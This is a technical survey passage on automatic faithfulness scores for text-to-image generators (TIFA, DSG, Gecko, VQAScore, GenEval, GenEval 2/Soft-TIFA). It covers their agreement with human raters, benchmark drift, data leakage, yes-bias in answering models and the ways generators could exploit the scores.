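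### Gecko: changing the prompts and the rating method

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, measured how much results like these depend on which prompts are used and what the raters have to do. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. Half of their 2,000 prompts came from existing datasets. A language model wrote most of the other half so that the prompts would cover 12 skills and 36 narrower sub-skills, such as drawing long or nonsensical text.

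Raters judged the same images in four ways, producing about 108,000 annotations in total. They rated an image from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt it depicted correctly, answered DSG's yes/no questions about it, or chose the better of two images shown side by side.

The models' ranking depended on both the prompts and the rating method. Muse had the highest average on the skill-based prompts with all three single-image methods, and SDXL had the highest on the existing prompts. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four models, came a close second when people marked words or gave ratings from 1 to 5, but it came last when they answered DSG's questions.

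Some of these differences were too small to be reliable, so Wiles and colleagues also tested each pair of generators for statistical significance. SDXL's lead over Muse then mostly disappeared, but other conflicts remained. On the existing prompts, Muse was significantly better than Imagen when raters marked words, but significantly worse when they compared images side by side.

A bad question can distort scores based on human answers as well as automatic ones. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", raters who marked words gave all four generators full marks. DSG's questions asked whether there were cars, so correct human answers gave three of the generators a score of 0.5 and the fourth 0.67. With a model answering, DSG gave all four 0.25. A study that collects human judgments through a score's own questions therefore can't detect flaws in those questions.

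Raters agreed most consistently when they marked words, with an alpha between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the generator and prompts. For ratings from 1 to 5, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. Wiles and colleagues then kept only the 1,256 prompts on which raters agreed fairly well. On the skill-based prompts that remained, all four methods ranked the generators in the same order. However, this filtering may have left prompts that are easier than the ones people really use. Even on these prompts, the ratings of single images predicted people's side-by-side choices only about 70% of the time.

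The best score also depended on the task. These are the results on the existing prompts:

| Score (answering model) | Correlation with 1–5 ratings (ρ) | Side-by-side choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| TIFA (PaLI) | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| DSG (PaLI) | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Gecko (PaLI) | 0.55 | 62.1% |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1% |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2% |

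CLIPScore had by far the lowest correlation with human ratings, yet it predicted people's choices between images better than TIFA and DSG did. This is probably because TIFA and DSG often gave two images the same score, as they did on Winoground. CLIPScore did worse at ranking the generators, where it was the only score that counted wins as losses.

### How Gecko's score works

Gecko is also the name of the decomposition score that Wiles and colleagues built by changing TIFA in three ways, two of which affect the questions and answers. First, a language model numbers the words in the prompt that an image could show, for example "A {1}[red colored] {2}[dog]", and then writes a question and answer for each numbered item, which makes it harder to skip part of the prompt. Second, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another removes the question-answer pairs that the prompt doesn't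 support.

The third change replaces right-or-wrong marking. For each question, the answering model gives every possible answer a score, and Gecko uses the expected answer's share of the total:

$$\text{Gecko}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{i,\text{expected}}}{\sum_k s_{i,k}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for "Is the dog black?", the question adds 0.6 to the sum, whereas TIFA would add 1.

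Wiles and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured the Pearson correlation with 1–5 human ratings on the existing prompts. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with partial credit and to 0.51 with the filter. The answering model stayed the same, so a good part of TIFA's disagreement with human raters came from its questions and scoring. On TIFA's 800 images, Gecko reached 0.64, compared with 0.57 for DSG using the same two models.

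### No score is best for every type of prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores with existing human ratings of 2,400 images. The prompts fell into eight types, and the images came from six generators based on early versions of Stable Diffusion. The table shows Spearman's ρ for four of the scores and which of the twelve was best.

| Type of prompt | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | ImageReward | Best of twelve |
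|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.52 | ImageReward |
| Texture | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | ImageReward |
| Position in two dimensions | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.39 | VQAScore |
| Position in depth | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.40 | DSG |
| Other relations | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | HPS, 0.54 |
| Number | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 | TIFA |
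| Complex prompts | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.42 | VQAScore |

DA Score is a decomposition score with questions about each object and its attributes, and HPS is a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. Six scores each rank first on at least one type. With only a few hundred images per type, gaps of a few hundredths could be chance, but TIFA's fall from 0.68 on colour to 0.20 on depth is too large to be chance. The chase in the running example belongs to "other relations", where no score got above 0.54. A generator trained on any of these scores would get a fairly reliable signal about the colours of the two animals and a much weaker one about which one is chasing the other.

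Kasaei and colleagues also plotted the distribution of scores. The question-answering scores clustered near 1.0, so they did little to distinguish the better images from one another. People compare images in that range when they pick the best of several or train a generator that is already fairly good.

*EvalMuse-40K* (2024) reports that automatic scores tend to be least accurate on the skills that generators are worst at. Counting was an exception, because generators often draw the wrong number of things but this mistake is comparatively easy to detect. PaLI had trouble with counting a year earlier, which suggests that how easy the mistake is to detect depends on the model answering the questions.

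### Current answering models

Better answering models have raised the correlations. Ramos and colleagues reran the scores in 2026 on three sets of rated images, including TIFA's and GenAI-Bench's. On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore's ρ was 0.55 with the original CLIP-FlanT5, 0.63 with the small Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.70 with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. On TIFA's images, ρ was 0.70 with CLIP-FlanT5, fell to 0.66 with Qwen3-VL-4B and rose to 0.74 with Qwen3.5-27B.

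With Qwen3.5-27B answering for every score, neither decomposition nor single-question scoring agreed better with human raters on all three image sets. On GenAI-Bench, the single-question VQAScore had a correlation of 0.70, against 0.55 for both DSG and Soft-TIFA, the decomposition score that uses probabilities. On TIFA's images, the correlations were 0.76 for Soft-TIFA, 0.74 for VQAScore and 0.67 for DSG. Depict, Ramos and colleagues' own score, averages a decomposition score and a single-question score, and it had the highest correlation on all three sets. Its lead over the next best score was clear only on GenAI-Bench (0.72 against 0.70). On the other two sets, the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

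Vision-language models still have trouble judging negation. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people labelled 600 generated images, with three labels per image. When current vision-language models judged the same images, their verdicts changed with the wording of the question, such as whether a negated statement was phrased in positive or negative form.

Ramos and colleagues' comparison uses new answering models, but many of its images come from older generators, dating from 2022 or earlier for TIFA and 2023 or earlier for GenAI-Bench. Measuring agreement on images from newer generators requires separate studies, such as GenEval 2's human study.

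### Ordinary images and selected images

In all these studies, people rated images that nobody had picked for their high scores. Li and colleagues also had people rate images selected by VQAScore, but we can learn little about such images from an ordinary correlation.

Suppose a generator draws 1,000 images of a black dog chasing a white cat. The score is correct for 960 of them: 470 score 0.4, 470 score 0.8, and 20 are fully faithful and score 1. The other 40 should score 0.4, but something in them causes the answering model to answer wrongly, so they also score 1.

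Over all 1,000 images, the Pearson correlation between the score and true faithfulness is about 0.85, which is higher than any correlation with human ratings in this section. Suppose someone generates 100 images and keeps one with the highest score. That image will almost certainly have full marks, because the chance that none of the 100 does is about 0.2%. But two thirds of the images with full marks are the ones that fooled the model. The average faithfulness of all images with full marks is (20 × 1 + 40 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.6, the same as the average over all 1,000 images, so choosing by score is no better on average than choosing at random.

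The correlation stays high because it gives every image equal weight, and only 4% of the images are scored incorrectly. Selection draws only on the 60 highest-scoring images, where most scores are wrong, and ignores the other 940, where every score is correct. A study would have to collect human ratings of the highest-scoring images separately to detect the problem.

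## How agreement changes as generators improve

A score that agrees with human raters when researchers introduce it can agree with them less a few years later, because newer generators produce images unlike those in the original study. Researchers call this benchmark drift. The best evidence comes from GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other generators have used to report their progress.

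### GenEval at its release

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks images without asking questions. It fills simple templates, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", with random words to produce 553 prompts. These test whether a generator can draw one object, two objects or a given number of objects (two to four), get a colour right, place one object relative to another, and give two objects different colours.

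GenEval uses an object detector to outline each object in the image. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and GenEval's prompts mention only the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. GenEval counts the outlines and compares their centres to tell which object is above or to the left of the other. To check colour, it cuts out each object, puts it on a grey background and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. In the running example, GenEval could check the two animals and their colours but not the chase.

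Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images, two thirds of them from generators and the rest from the web. GenEval agreed with the human verdict 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval's agreement with them rose to 91%. Ghosh and colleagues already noticed that clip art and overlapping objects could confuse the detector, but such images were rare enough to have little effect on the results.

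### The 2025 audit

Two years later, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators from 2022 to 2025. Three people judged each image, and the majority decided. For six of the generators, they also judged images made from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. This came to 23,226 annotations in total. The table shows the share of correct images for the original prompts.

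| Generator | According to GenEval | According to people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −18 |

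GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's generator also known as Nano Banana. Papers on new generators often claim gains of 2 to 3 points over the previous best, so errors of this size can reverse a ranking. GenEval put Bagel 3.4 points ahead of Gemini, while people put Gemini 5.4 points ahead of Bagel.

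With the longer prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, and at least 94.8% of the images from each of the other three recent generators. GenEval's prompts had become too easy to separate the best generators, but it scored the same images at 80% to 87%, so the generators still appeared to have room to improve. *Echo-4o* (2025) also found recent generators clustered between 0.8 and 0.9 on GenEval, and introduced a harder version with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

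### Why the gap widened

Some of GenEval's mistakes come from what the detector learned. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and the image failed. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel put a toothbrush in the sky over a bus, and the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. *Echo-4o* describes the same kind of failure, in which the checker often rejected correct images of a green hot dog.

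However, some of the widening would have happened even if GenEval were as accurate on new images as on old ones, because the same error rates lower a better generator's score more. Suppose GenEval wrongly fails 15% of correct images and wrongly passes 15% of incorrect ones, which is roughly in line with its accuracy at release. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 42.5% of its images right, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, and its score would be 0.425 × 0.85 + 0.575 × 0.15 = 44.8%, which matches the score GenEval reported. A generator that gets 93.1% right produces few incorrect images that could pass by mistake, so its score would be 80.2%, about 13 points too low.

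This calculation accounts for most, but not all, of Gemini's gap. Gemini's GenEval score was only 75.4%, while Qwen-Image, which had almost the same human score, got 81.4%. Something about Gemini's images besides how many were correct must have made them harder for GenEval to judge.

GenEval's errors here are drift, not gaming. When a generator games a score, the score rises more than faithfulness does. From Stable Diffusion XL to Gemini, GenEval's score rose by 21.9 points and the human score by 36.5, so GenEval understated the improvement. Because these scores are averages, they can't rule out gaming on particular prompts. GenEval could have wrongly passed a few images while wrongly failing a larger number.

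### GenEval 2: harder prompts

Kamath and colleagues then built a replacement, again from templates. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, along with 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. One prompt, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", has seven atoms: two objects, two attributes, two numbers and one relation.

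People marked each atom as right or wrong in the images for half of the prompts. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of the atoms right, but only 35.8% of its images had every atom right. A gap this large is expected, because a generator that gets each atom right 85.3% of the time and makes independent mistakes would get all seven atoms of a prompt right only 33% of the time.

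Without prompt rewriting, Gemini got 58% of the three-atom prompts completely right and 4% of the ten-atom ones. It almost always drew the right objects, but only about 70% of its counts and positions were correct. Even the best of the eight generators therefore has a lot of room to improve on the new benchmark, unlike on the original GenEval.

### Soft-TIFA: probabilities in place of right and wrong

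GenEval 2 has its own decomposition score, Soft-TIFA, which changes TIFA in two ways. The questions, one per atom, come from the same templates as the prompts rather than from a language model, which could leave part of the prompt out. Soft-TIFA also scores each question by the probability *p*ᵢ that the answering model gives to the expected answer, such as "four" for "How many bicycles are in the image?", instead of marking the answer right or wrong.

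Kamath and colleagues average these probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many atoms are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the whole image is right, because a single low probability lowers it much more than it lowers the AM.

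For the picture in which the cat chases the dog, the answering model might give the expected answer a probability of 0.95 for each animal and each colour and 0.10 for the chase. The arithmetic mean would then be (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.78, about the same as TIFA's 4/5. The geometric mean would be lower, (0.95⁴ × 0.10)^(1/5) = 0.61, but still high for an image that a person would mark as wrong.

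A mistake lowers the geometric mean more when the answering model is more confident that the image is wrong. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Flux.1-dev drew the wrong number of both bicycles and cows, and the answering model gave each expected number a probability below one in ten million. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

A generator could exploit this during training. If it drew the two animals so that nobody could tell which was chasing the other, and the probability for the chase rose from 0.10 to 0.50, the geometric mean would rise from 0.61 to 0.84. The image still wouldn't clearly show what the prompt asks for.

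### How well Soft-TIFA agrees with people

Kamath and colleagues measured how well each score separates images that people marked as fully correct from the rest. The table shows the AUROC for four answering models, with the original and rewritten prompts combined. Soft-TIFA here is the geometric mean.

| Answering model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 89.8% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
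| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 90.0% | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 91.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA did best with all three Qwen models and varied little among them. VQAScore gained more than five points from the oldest Qwen model to the newest. With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, so the advantage of splitting up the prompt depends on which model answers.

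Soft-TIFA also had an advantage because its questions came from the same templates as the prompts. When people write prompts freely, a language model has to write the questions. On GenAI-Bench, whose prompts come from designers, Ramos and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed with raters much better than Soft-TIFA did.

Like the correlations with human ratings, these percentages pool images from all prompts, which probably inflates them. Most correct images come from short prompts, so a score that simply favoured short prompts would beat chance.

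### Drift in the answering models

The three Qwen models came out at different times, so Kamath and colleagues could test whether question-based scores drift too. They calculated the AUROC separately for each of the eight generators. With VQAScore, each answering model agreed well with people on generators older than itself, and less and less on newer ones. Replacing GenEval's detector with a vision-language model therefore doesn't prevent drift.

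Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about a single atom is less sensitive to changes in how images look. This is plausible, because a model may recognise a cow in an unfamiliar style more easily than it can check seven facts at once. But they did not test this explanation directly, and they warn that Soft-TIFA could drift over a longer period.

The prompts alone could produce a similar pattern. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only ten images completely right, all for prompts with three or four atoms, and these are easy to tell apart from failures on longer prompts. Newer generators also succeed on some of the longer prompts, so their successes are harder to tell from their failures, whichever model answers the questions. But this wouldn't explain why agreement fell later for newer answering models, since all three judged the same images. That timing is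 the best evidence that the answering models drift. Qwen3-VL, the model that Kamath and colleagues recommend, came out after all eight generators, so the study doesn't tell us how well it will do on later ones.

### Scores that are too high

Soft-TIFA ranks images well, but its geometric mean overstates how often a generator gets the whole prompt right. Gemini's geometric mean was 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of its images fully correct. Qwen-Image's was 33.8, compared with 26.8% judged fully correct, and the mean was also too high for the other six generators. GenEval, by contrast, scores recent models too low.

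Part of the reason is the formula, which gives partial credit where a person gives none, and gives more of it as prompts get longer. An image with one atom at 0.10 and four at 0.95 scores 0.61, but with nine at 0.95 it scores 0.76. A Soft-TIFA score of 45 therefore doesn't mean that 45% of images are correct.

The arithmetic mean was closer to human judgment, giving Gemini 82.8 when people judged 84.4% of its atoms correct, but it still hides a large error on verbs. Averaged over Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people accepted 65.0% of the verb atoms, such as "chasing" and "jumping over", while Soft-TIFA scored them at 31.4. A generator that draws a chase correctly could easily get a low score for it.

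None of this shows how Soft-TIFA would behave under optimization, because nobody had trained the eight generators against it. Even with an AUROC of 94.5%, an incorrect image scores higher than a correct one in about one random pair in 20, and training could push a generator toward the kinds of incorrect image that do so. Kamath and colleagues' claim that Soft-TIFA is less prone to drift applies to generators that change for other reasons, not to one that learns from the score itself.

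### How 2026 generators score

GenEval 2 was still difficult for openly available generators in 2026. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 31.0 for Z-Image-Turbo, a small and fast generator, and 29.0 for Qwen-Image-2512, an updated Qwen-Image. Like the other overall GenEval 2 scores below, these are geometric means. Both were lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 44.6. When a vision-language model checked each image and rewrote the prompt for up to five rounds, the two scores rose to 63.5 and 70.4 without any training. Both were then higher than the unaided score of Nano Banana 2, a newer Google generator.

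Expert ratings from the same year disagree sharply with both benchmarks. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen-Image scored 3.04 and its update, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 5.62, although the update had scored lower than the original on GenEval 2. Nano Banana Pro, another of Google's generators, scored 8.65. Yet *Mage-Flow* (2026), which still reports GenEval scores, lists Nano Banana Pro at 0.83, below Qwen-Image at 0.87.

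The experts judged images for different prompts, so the graders' errors may not be the only reason. A generator can be good at short template sentences but bad at the requests professionals care about. Either way, a lead of a few points on GenEval is very weak evidence of which current generator is more faithful. Measurements vary even for the same generator. He and colleagues got 0.66 for Qwen-Image-2512 on GenEval, while Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, got about 0.75.

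### Training on prompts that resemble the benchmark

A generator's score can also rise because its training data resembles the test. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) documents this with BLIP3o-60k, a public set of about 60,000 prompts paired with images made by GPT-4o. About 7,000 of the pairs nearly duplicate GenEval's templates.

The researchers fine-tuned a generator on the full set and again without those pairs. The GenEval score was 84.95 with the pairs and 80.88 without. The score on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, changed by only 0.05. When they instead trained the generator to reconstruct images from visual features, without using the captions, removing the pairs lowered the GenEval score by only 0.45. This suggests that most of the four-point gain came from the wording of the captions.

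A four-point gain is larger than many papers report as progress, but it doesn't show that GenEval's detector passed images it should have failed. The generator may have become better at drawing "a photo of four clocks", in which case the detector correctly passed more of its images. The score would then mislead only someone who takes it as evidence about other prompts. The score was gamed only if the detector misjudged the images, and telling whether it did requires human ratings of those images.

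Training on such data doesn't rule out real improvement either. The generator *BLIP3-o* (2025), whose developers created the dataset, scored 0.84 on GenEval against 0.80 for a rival, Janus Pro, but 81.6 against 84.2 on DPG-Bench. People disagreed with the DPG-Bench scores when they compared the two generators' images for about 1,000 of its prompts, preferring BLIP3-o's for how well they matched the prompt.

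Some researchers deliberately train on benchmark-like prompts. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) used GenEval's scripts to produce training prompts. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) included GenEval among its rewards and then reported GenEval 2 as an additional test. Reporting both is better than reporting GenEval alone, but the two benchmarks share many objects, colours and sentence patterns, so some of what a generator learns for one will help on the other.

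### Training on GenEval 2

By the autumn of 2026, researchers were also training generators on prompts from GenEval 2. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used 400 of its prompts for training and the other 400 for testing. During training, a vision-language model identified a mistake in each faulty image, and the generator learned from the difference between a description with the mistake and one with the correction. They did not use Soft-TIFA as the reward.

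Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score on the test prompts rose from 33.9 to 45.3. The model that found the mistakes, Qwen3-VL-32B, is a larger relative of the one that answers Soft-TIFA's questions, so the generator could have learned to produce images that both models wrongly accept. To check this, Li, Chen and colleagues also scored the images with InternVL3.5, a model from another family, and that score rose from 50.4 to 59.2. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks of the Qwen family, though vision-language models from different families may still share some mistakes.

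The gains were smaller on benchmarks that don't use GenEval 2's templates. The same generator improved from 73.9 to 77.3 on GenEval and from 82.9 to 84.1 on OneIG-Bench, which has more varied scenes. The scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the improvement is specific to GenEval 2's style of prompt. Holding the 400 test prompts out of training can't show this, because the training and test prompts share the same templates and 40 objects.

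Wu and colleagues also trained on prompts in the style of GenEval 2, without using the score as a reward. With feedback from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, Qwen-Image-2512 improved only from 32.97 to 35.53. With feedback from a Qwen model and no further check on the revised prompts, its score fell slightly. Qwen-Image-2.1, which they describe as the stronger generator, rose from 13.30 to 40.37. Its starting score is oddly low, since Stable Diffusion 3 medium scored 21.3 in Kamath and colleagues' study. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to these prompts or settings.

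Li, Chen and colleagues also ran a test that shows a limit of Soft-TIFA. They told the model that finds mistakes to put warm sunset light into every scene it described. With two earlier training methods, the generator learned to add this light too, and at least 82% of the resulting test images had unrequested sunset light. One of those methods still raised Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score from 31.8 to 37.6. Ignoring the light is correct for a faithfulness score, since an image can be faithful and contain things the prompt doesn't mention. But a user who asks for four brown monkeys and gets a sunset every time probably wouldn't think the generator had improved.

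*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) proposes generating new prompts for each evaluation so that developers cannot tune a generator to a fixed list. If the new prompts also vary in structure and vocabulary, this should help against the kind of leakage found in BLIP3o-60k. New prompts do not correct errors in the model that judges the images, and a generator can learn to exploit those errors as easily on new prompts as on old ones.

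## Controlled tests of the scores themselves

Human ratings show how often a score is right, but not what it responds to. To test that, researchers change one thing, such as the colour of an object in the image, the wording of a question or the answering model, and check whether the score changes as it should. Many of these tests compare images for the same prompt, as people do when they pick the best of several.

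### T2IScoreScore: one more error at a time

Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore from 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, arranged in graphs by the errors they contain. For the running example, a graph would start with faithful images, then branch to images with a grey cat and images in which the dog sits still. Both branches would lead to images with both errors. Each step adds an error, so a good score should fall each time. The test never compares the grey cat with the sitting dog, because people may disagree about which is worse.

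The ordering test measures Spearman's correlation along each path, multiplied by 100. The separation test compares neighbouring groups of images using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. The result is 100 when the groups' scores don't overlap.

The graphs come in three kinds. For the first, the researchers generated images from prompts with parts left out. The second uses stock photographs. For the third, they ran generators many times on one prompt and sorted the resulting mistakes. These natural errors are closest to the errors that a score is used to detect in practice. The table shows the ordering results.

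| Answering model | TIFA, all graphs | TIFA, natural errors | DSG, all graphs | DSG, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| BLIP | 73.8 | 64.0 | 76.6 | 61.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| Fuyu | 38.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 73.0 |

CLIPScore got 71.4 on all graphs and 69.3 on natural errors. Only four of the twelve combinations in the table beat it on natural errors. The best, DSG with GPT-4V, scored 3.7 points higher but used roughly a million times as much computation. Saxon and colleagues concluded that TIFA, DSG and the other newer scores they tried did not significantly outperform CLIPScore. They based this on the size of the gaps and reported no significance test.

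In their own results, switching the answering model from mPLUG to GPT-4V improved the ordering of natural errors by 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 for DSG. This doesn't support their argument that better answering models bring diminishing returns, which they base on a gain of less than 1%. The instructions given to the answering model also made a large difference. With the same questions and images, telling LLaVA-1.5 to answer concisely lowered DSG's result on natural errors from 70.0 to 54.2.

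### Which test favours which score

CLIPScore's advantage was clearest on separation, where it got 90.7 and the best question-based result, from TIFA with InstructBLIP, was 85.0. But the separation test ignores direction, so a score that reliably rated worse images higher would also do well. The test also favours scores that rarely tie. Assigning random numbers to images gives an average separation of about 57 when two neighbouring groups have three images each, and 100 when they have one each. Groups this small are common in T2IScoreScore, where on average 3.4 images share a prompt and a level of correctness.

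The ordering test has the opposite bias, as Saxon and colleagues point out. Suppose four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get 100, but scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get only 95, although they never rank an image above one with fewer errors. CLIPScore almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so it loses points this way more often than TIFA or DSG.

Ordering is still the better guide because it at least checks the direction. So with the 2023 answering models, splitting up the prompt gave at most a modest advantage in ranking images of the same prompt. The study didn't include VQAScore.

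### Questions that expect a "yes"

The answers a decomposition score expects can make it insensitive to errors. Ross and colleagues had Llama 2 write the questions for TIFA, VPEval and DSG, and had BLIP-2, a 2023 model, answer them. The prompts were captions from COCO and Winoground, and the images were the original photographs and the output of four generators.

On COCO, 57% of TIFA's questions were yes/no questions, and the expected answer was "yes" for 99.7% of those. The rest were multiple-choice, and the first option was correct for 94% of them. VPEval's questions were almost as lopsided, and the expected answer to every DSG question was "yes". Always answering "yes", or choosing the first option on multiple-choice questions, would therefore score about 97% on TIFA and VPEval and 100% on DSG.

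Such questions reward yes-bias because a mistaken "yes" can gain a point but almost never loses one. They also make the usual comparison with chance uninformative. Random answers scored 43.1% on TIFA, 39.1% on VPEval and 33.4% on DSG, and every generator easily beat these scores, but an answering model that leans towards "yes" would beat them even if the images were bad.

One generator also outscored the real photographs on TIFA, by 85.3% to 83.0%, and the same happened with VPEval, DSG and CLIPScore. Ross and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder to process because their scenes are richer and denser. People wrote the captions while looking at these photographs, so the photographs should pass nearly every question. Most of the 17 points they lose on TIFA probably come from errors in the captions, questions or answers. A generator that draws the requested objects large and in the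 middle could avoid some of those errors and overtake the photographs without being more faithful.

### Taking the image away

Ross and colleagues then replaced BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL, the language model their version of BLIP-2 was built on. The language model received the questions and answer choices but no image, and it scored only slightly below the full system. They took this as evidence that the image may not be strictly necessary.

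However, when they kept BLIP-2 but gave it randomly chosen images, every score fell sharply, so the scores depend at least partly on the image.

A simple model of the score reconciles these results. Let *f* be the share of atoms that the images really show. Let *t* be the share of "yes" answers when the atom is there, and *u* the share when it is not. If every question expects a "yes" and DSG's dependency rule is left out, the average score is:

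$$\text{score} = f\,t + (1-f)\,u$$

Suppose *t* is 95% and *u* is 40%. A generator that gets 80% of the atoms right then scores 84%, and one that gets 60% right scores 73%. Yes-bias shrinks the gap from 20 points to 11, but the better generator still scores higher. A text-only model that answers "yes" 84% of the time gives both generators 84%, because without an image its *t* and *u* are equal. It can therefore match the average score of a good generator, but it can't tell generators apart or choose between two images of the same prompt.

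Random images test *u* almost directly because they rarely show anything the prompt asks for, so *f* is close to 0. The sharp drop in scores shows that *u* was fairly low for gross mismatches, such as a picture of a kitchen for a prompt about a dog. As Ross and colleagues note, it doesn't show that the answering model is sensitive enough to detail. A trained generator would rarely make such a gross mistake, so near misses matter more, and *u* can be much higher for them.

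Another of their arguments that the scores make little use of the image is flawed. They found almost no correlation between the scores and what they call visual properties, such as imageability, which measures how easily a word calls up a mental picture. But these properties are ratings of the words in the prompt, so they are the same for every image of that prompt and can't show whether the score responds to the image.

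### The number of questions

On COCO, all three question-based scores had correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 with the number of questions, for every source of images. Ross and colleagues suggest that the question-writing stage alone may be enough to predict the scores, in which case the answering model could be dropped.

These correlations probably describe averages, not single images. On Winoground, a correlation of −0.44 for one generator was not statistically significant, which would be practically impossible with 769 images. TIFA, VPEval and DSG also have the same correlation as each other, to two decimals, for each source of COCO images, although they use different questions. Both facts make sense if the researchers first averaged the scores of all prompts with the same number of questions and then correlated a dozen or so averages. Such a correlation can be close to −1 even if the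 number of questions barely predicts the score of any one image.

The number of questions also can't explain differences between generators, because the questions were the same for every generator. GLIDE, an early generator, scored 64.7% on TIFA, and the best generator scored 85.3%. That difference can only come from the images and the answers.

TIFA's score is the share of questions answered correctly, so asking more questions doesn't by itself lower the expected score. If the answering model gets each question right 80% of the time, the expected score is 80% with five questions or with fifteen. Ross and colleagues say the scores fall because more questions give the model more chances to make a mistake, which would be true if one mistake failed the whole image. A likelier cause is that longer prompts ask for more details, which are harder to draw and check. With DSG, a longer chain of dependent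 questions can also lower the score.

The number of questions changes how much each error lowers the score. The reversed chase loses 20 points with five questions. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the training reward is still the share of questions answered "yes", but a language model writes an average of 18.2 questions per prompt, and up to 70 for the longest. With 18 questions, one wrong relation lowers the score by less than 6 points. A generator could then raise its score more by fixing two minor details than by getting the main action right.

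### What balanced questions would reveal

A set of questions is balanced if "yes" and "no" are each right half the time. For the running example, a language model could add "Is the dog white?" and "Is the cat black?", both with "no" as the expected answer. A program that always said "yes" would then score 50%. A text-only model might still do better by guessing what is plausible, for example by answering "no" when asked if a dog is green. A stricter test keeps the question and changes the image so that the right answer flips.

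Researchers already test answering models this way. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures yes-bias on such pairs as the share of "yes" answers minus the share for which "yes" is right. The same pairs would give *t* and *u* for a faithfulness score, and the formula above could then be turned around to estimate the true share of correct atoms:

$$f = \frac{\text{score} - u}{t - u}$$

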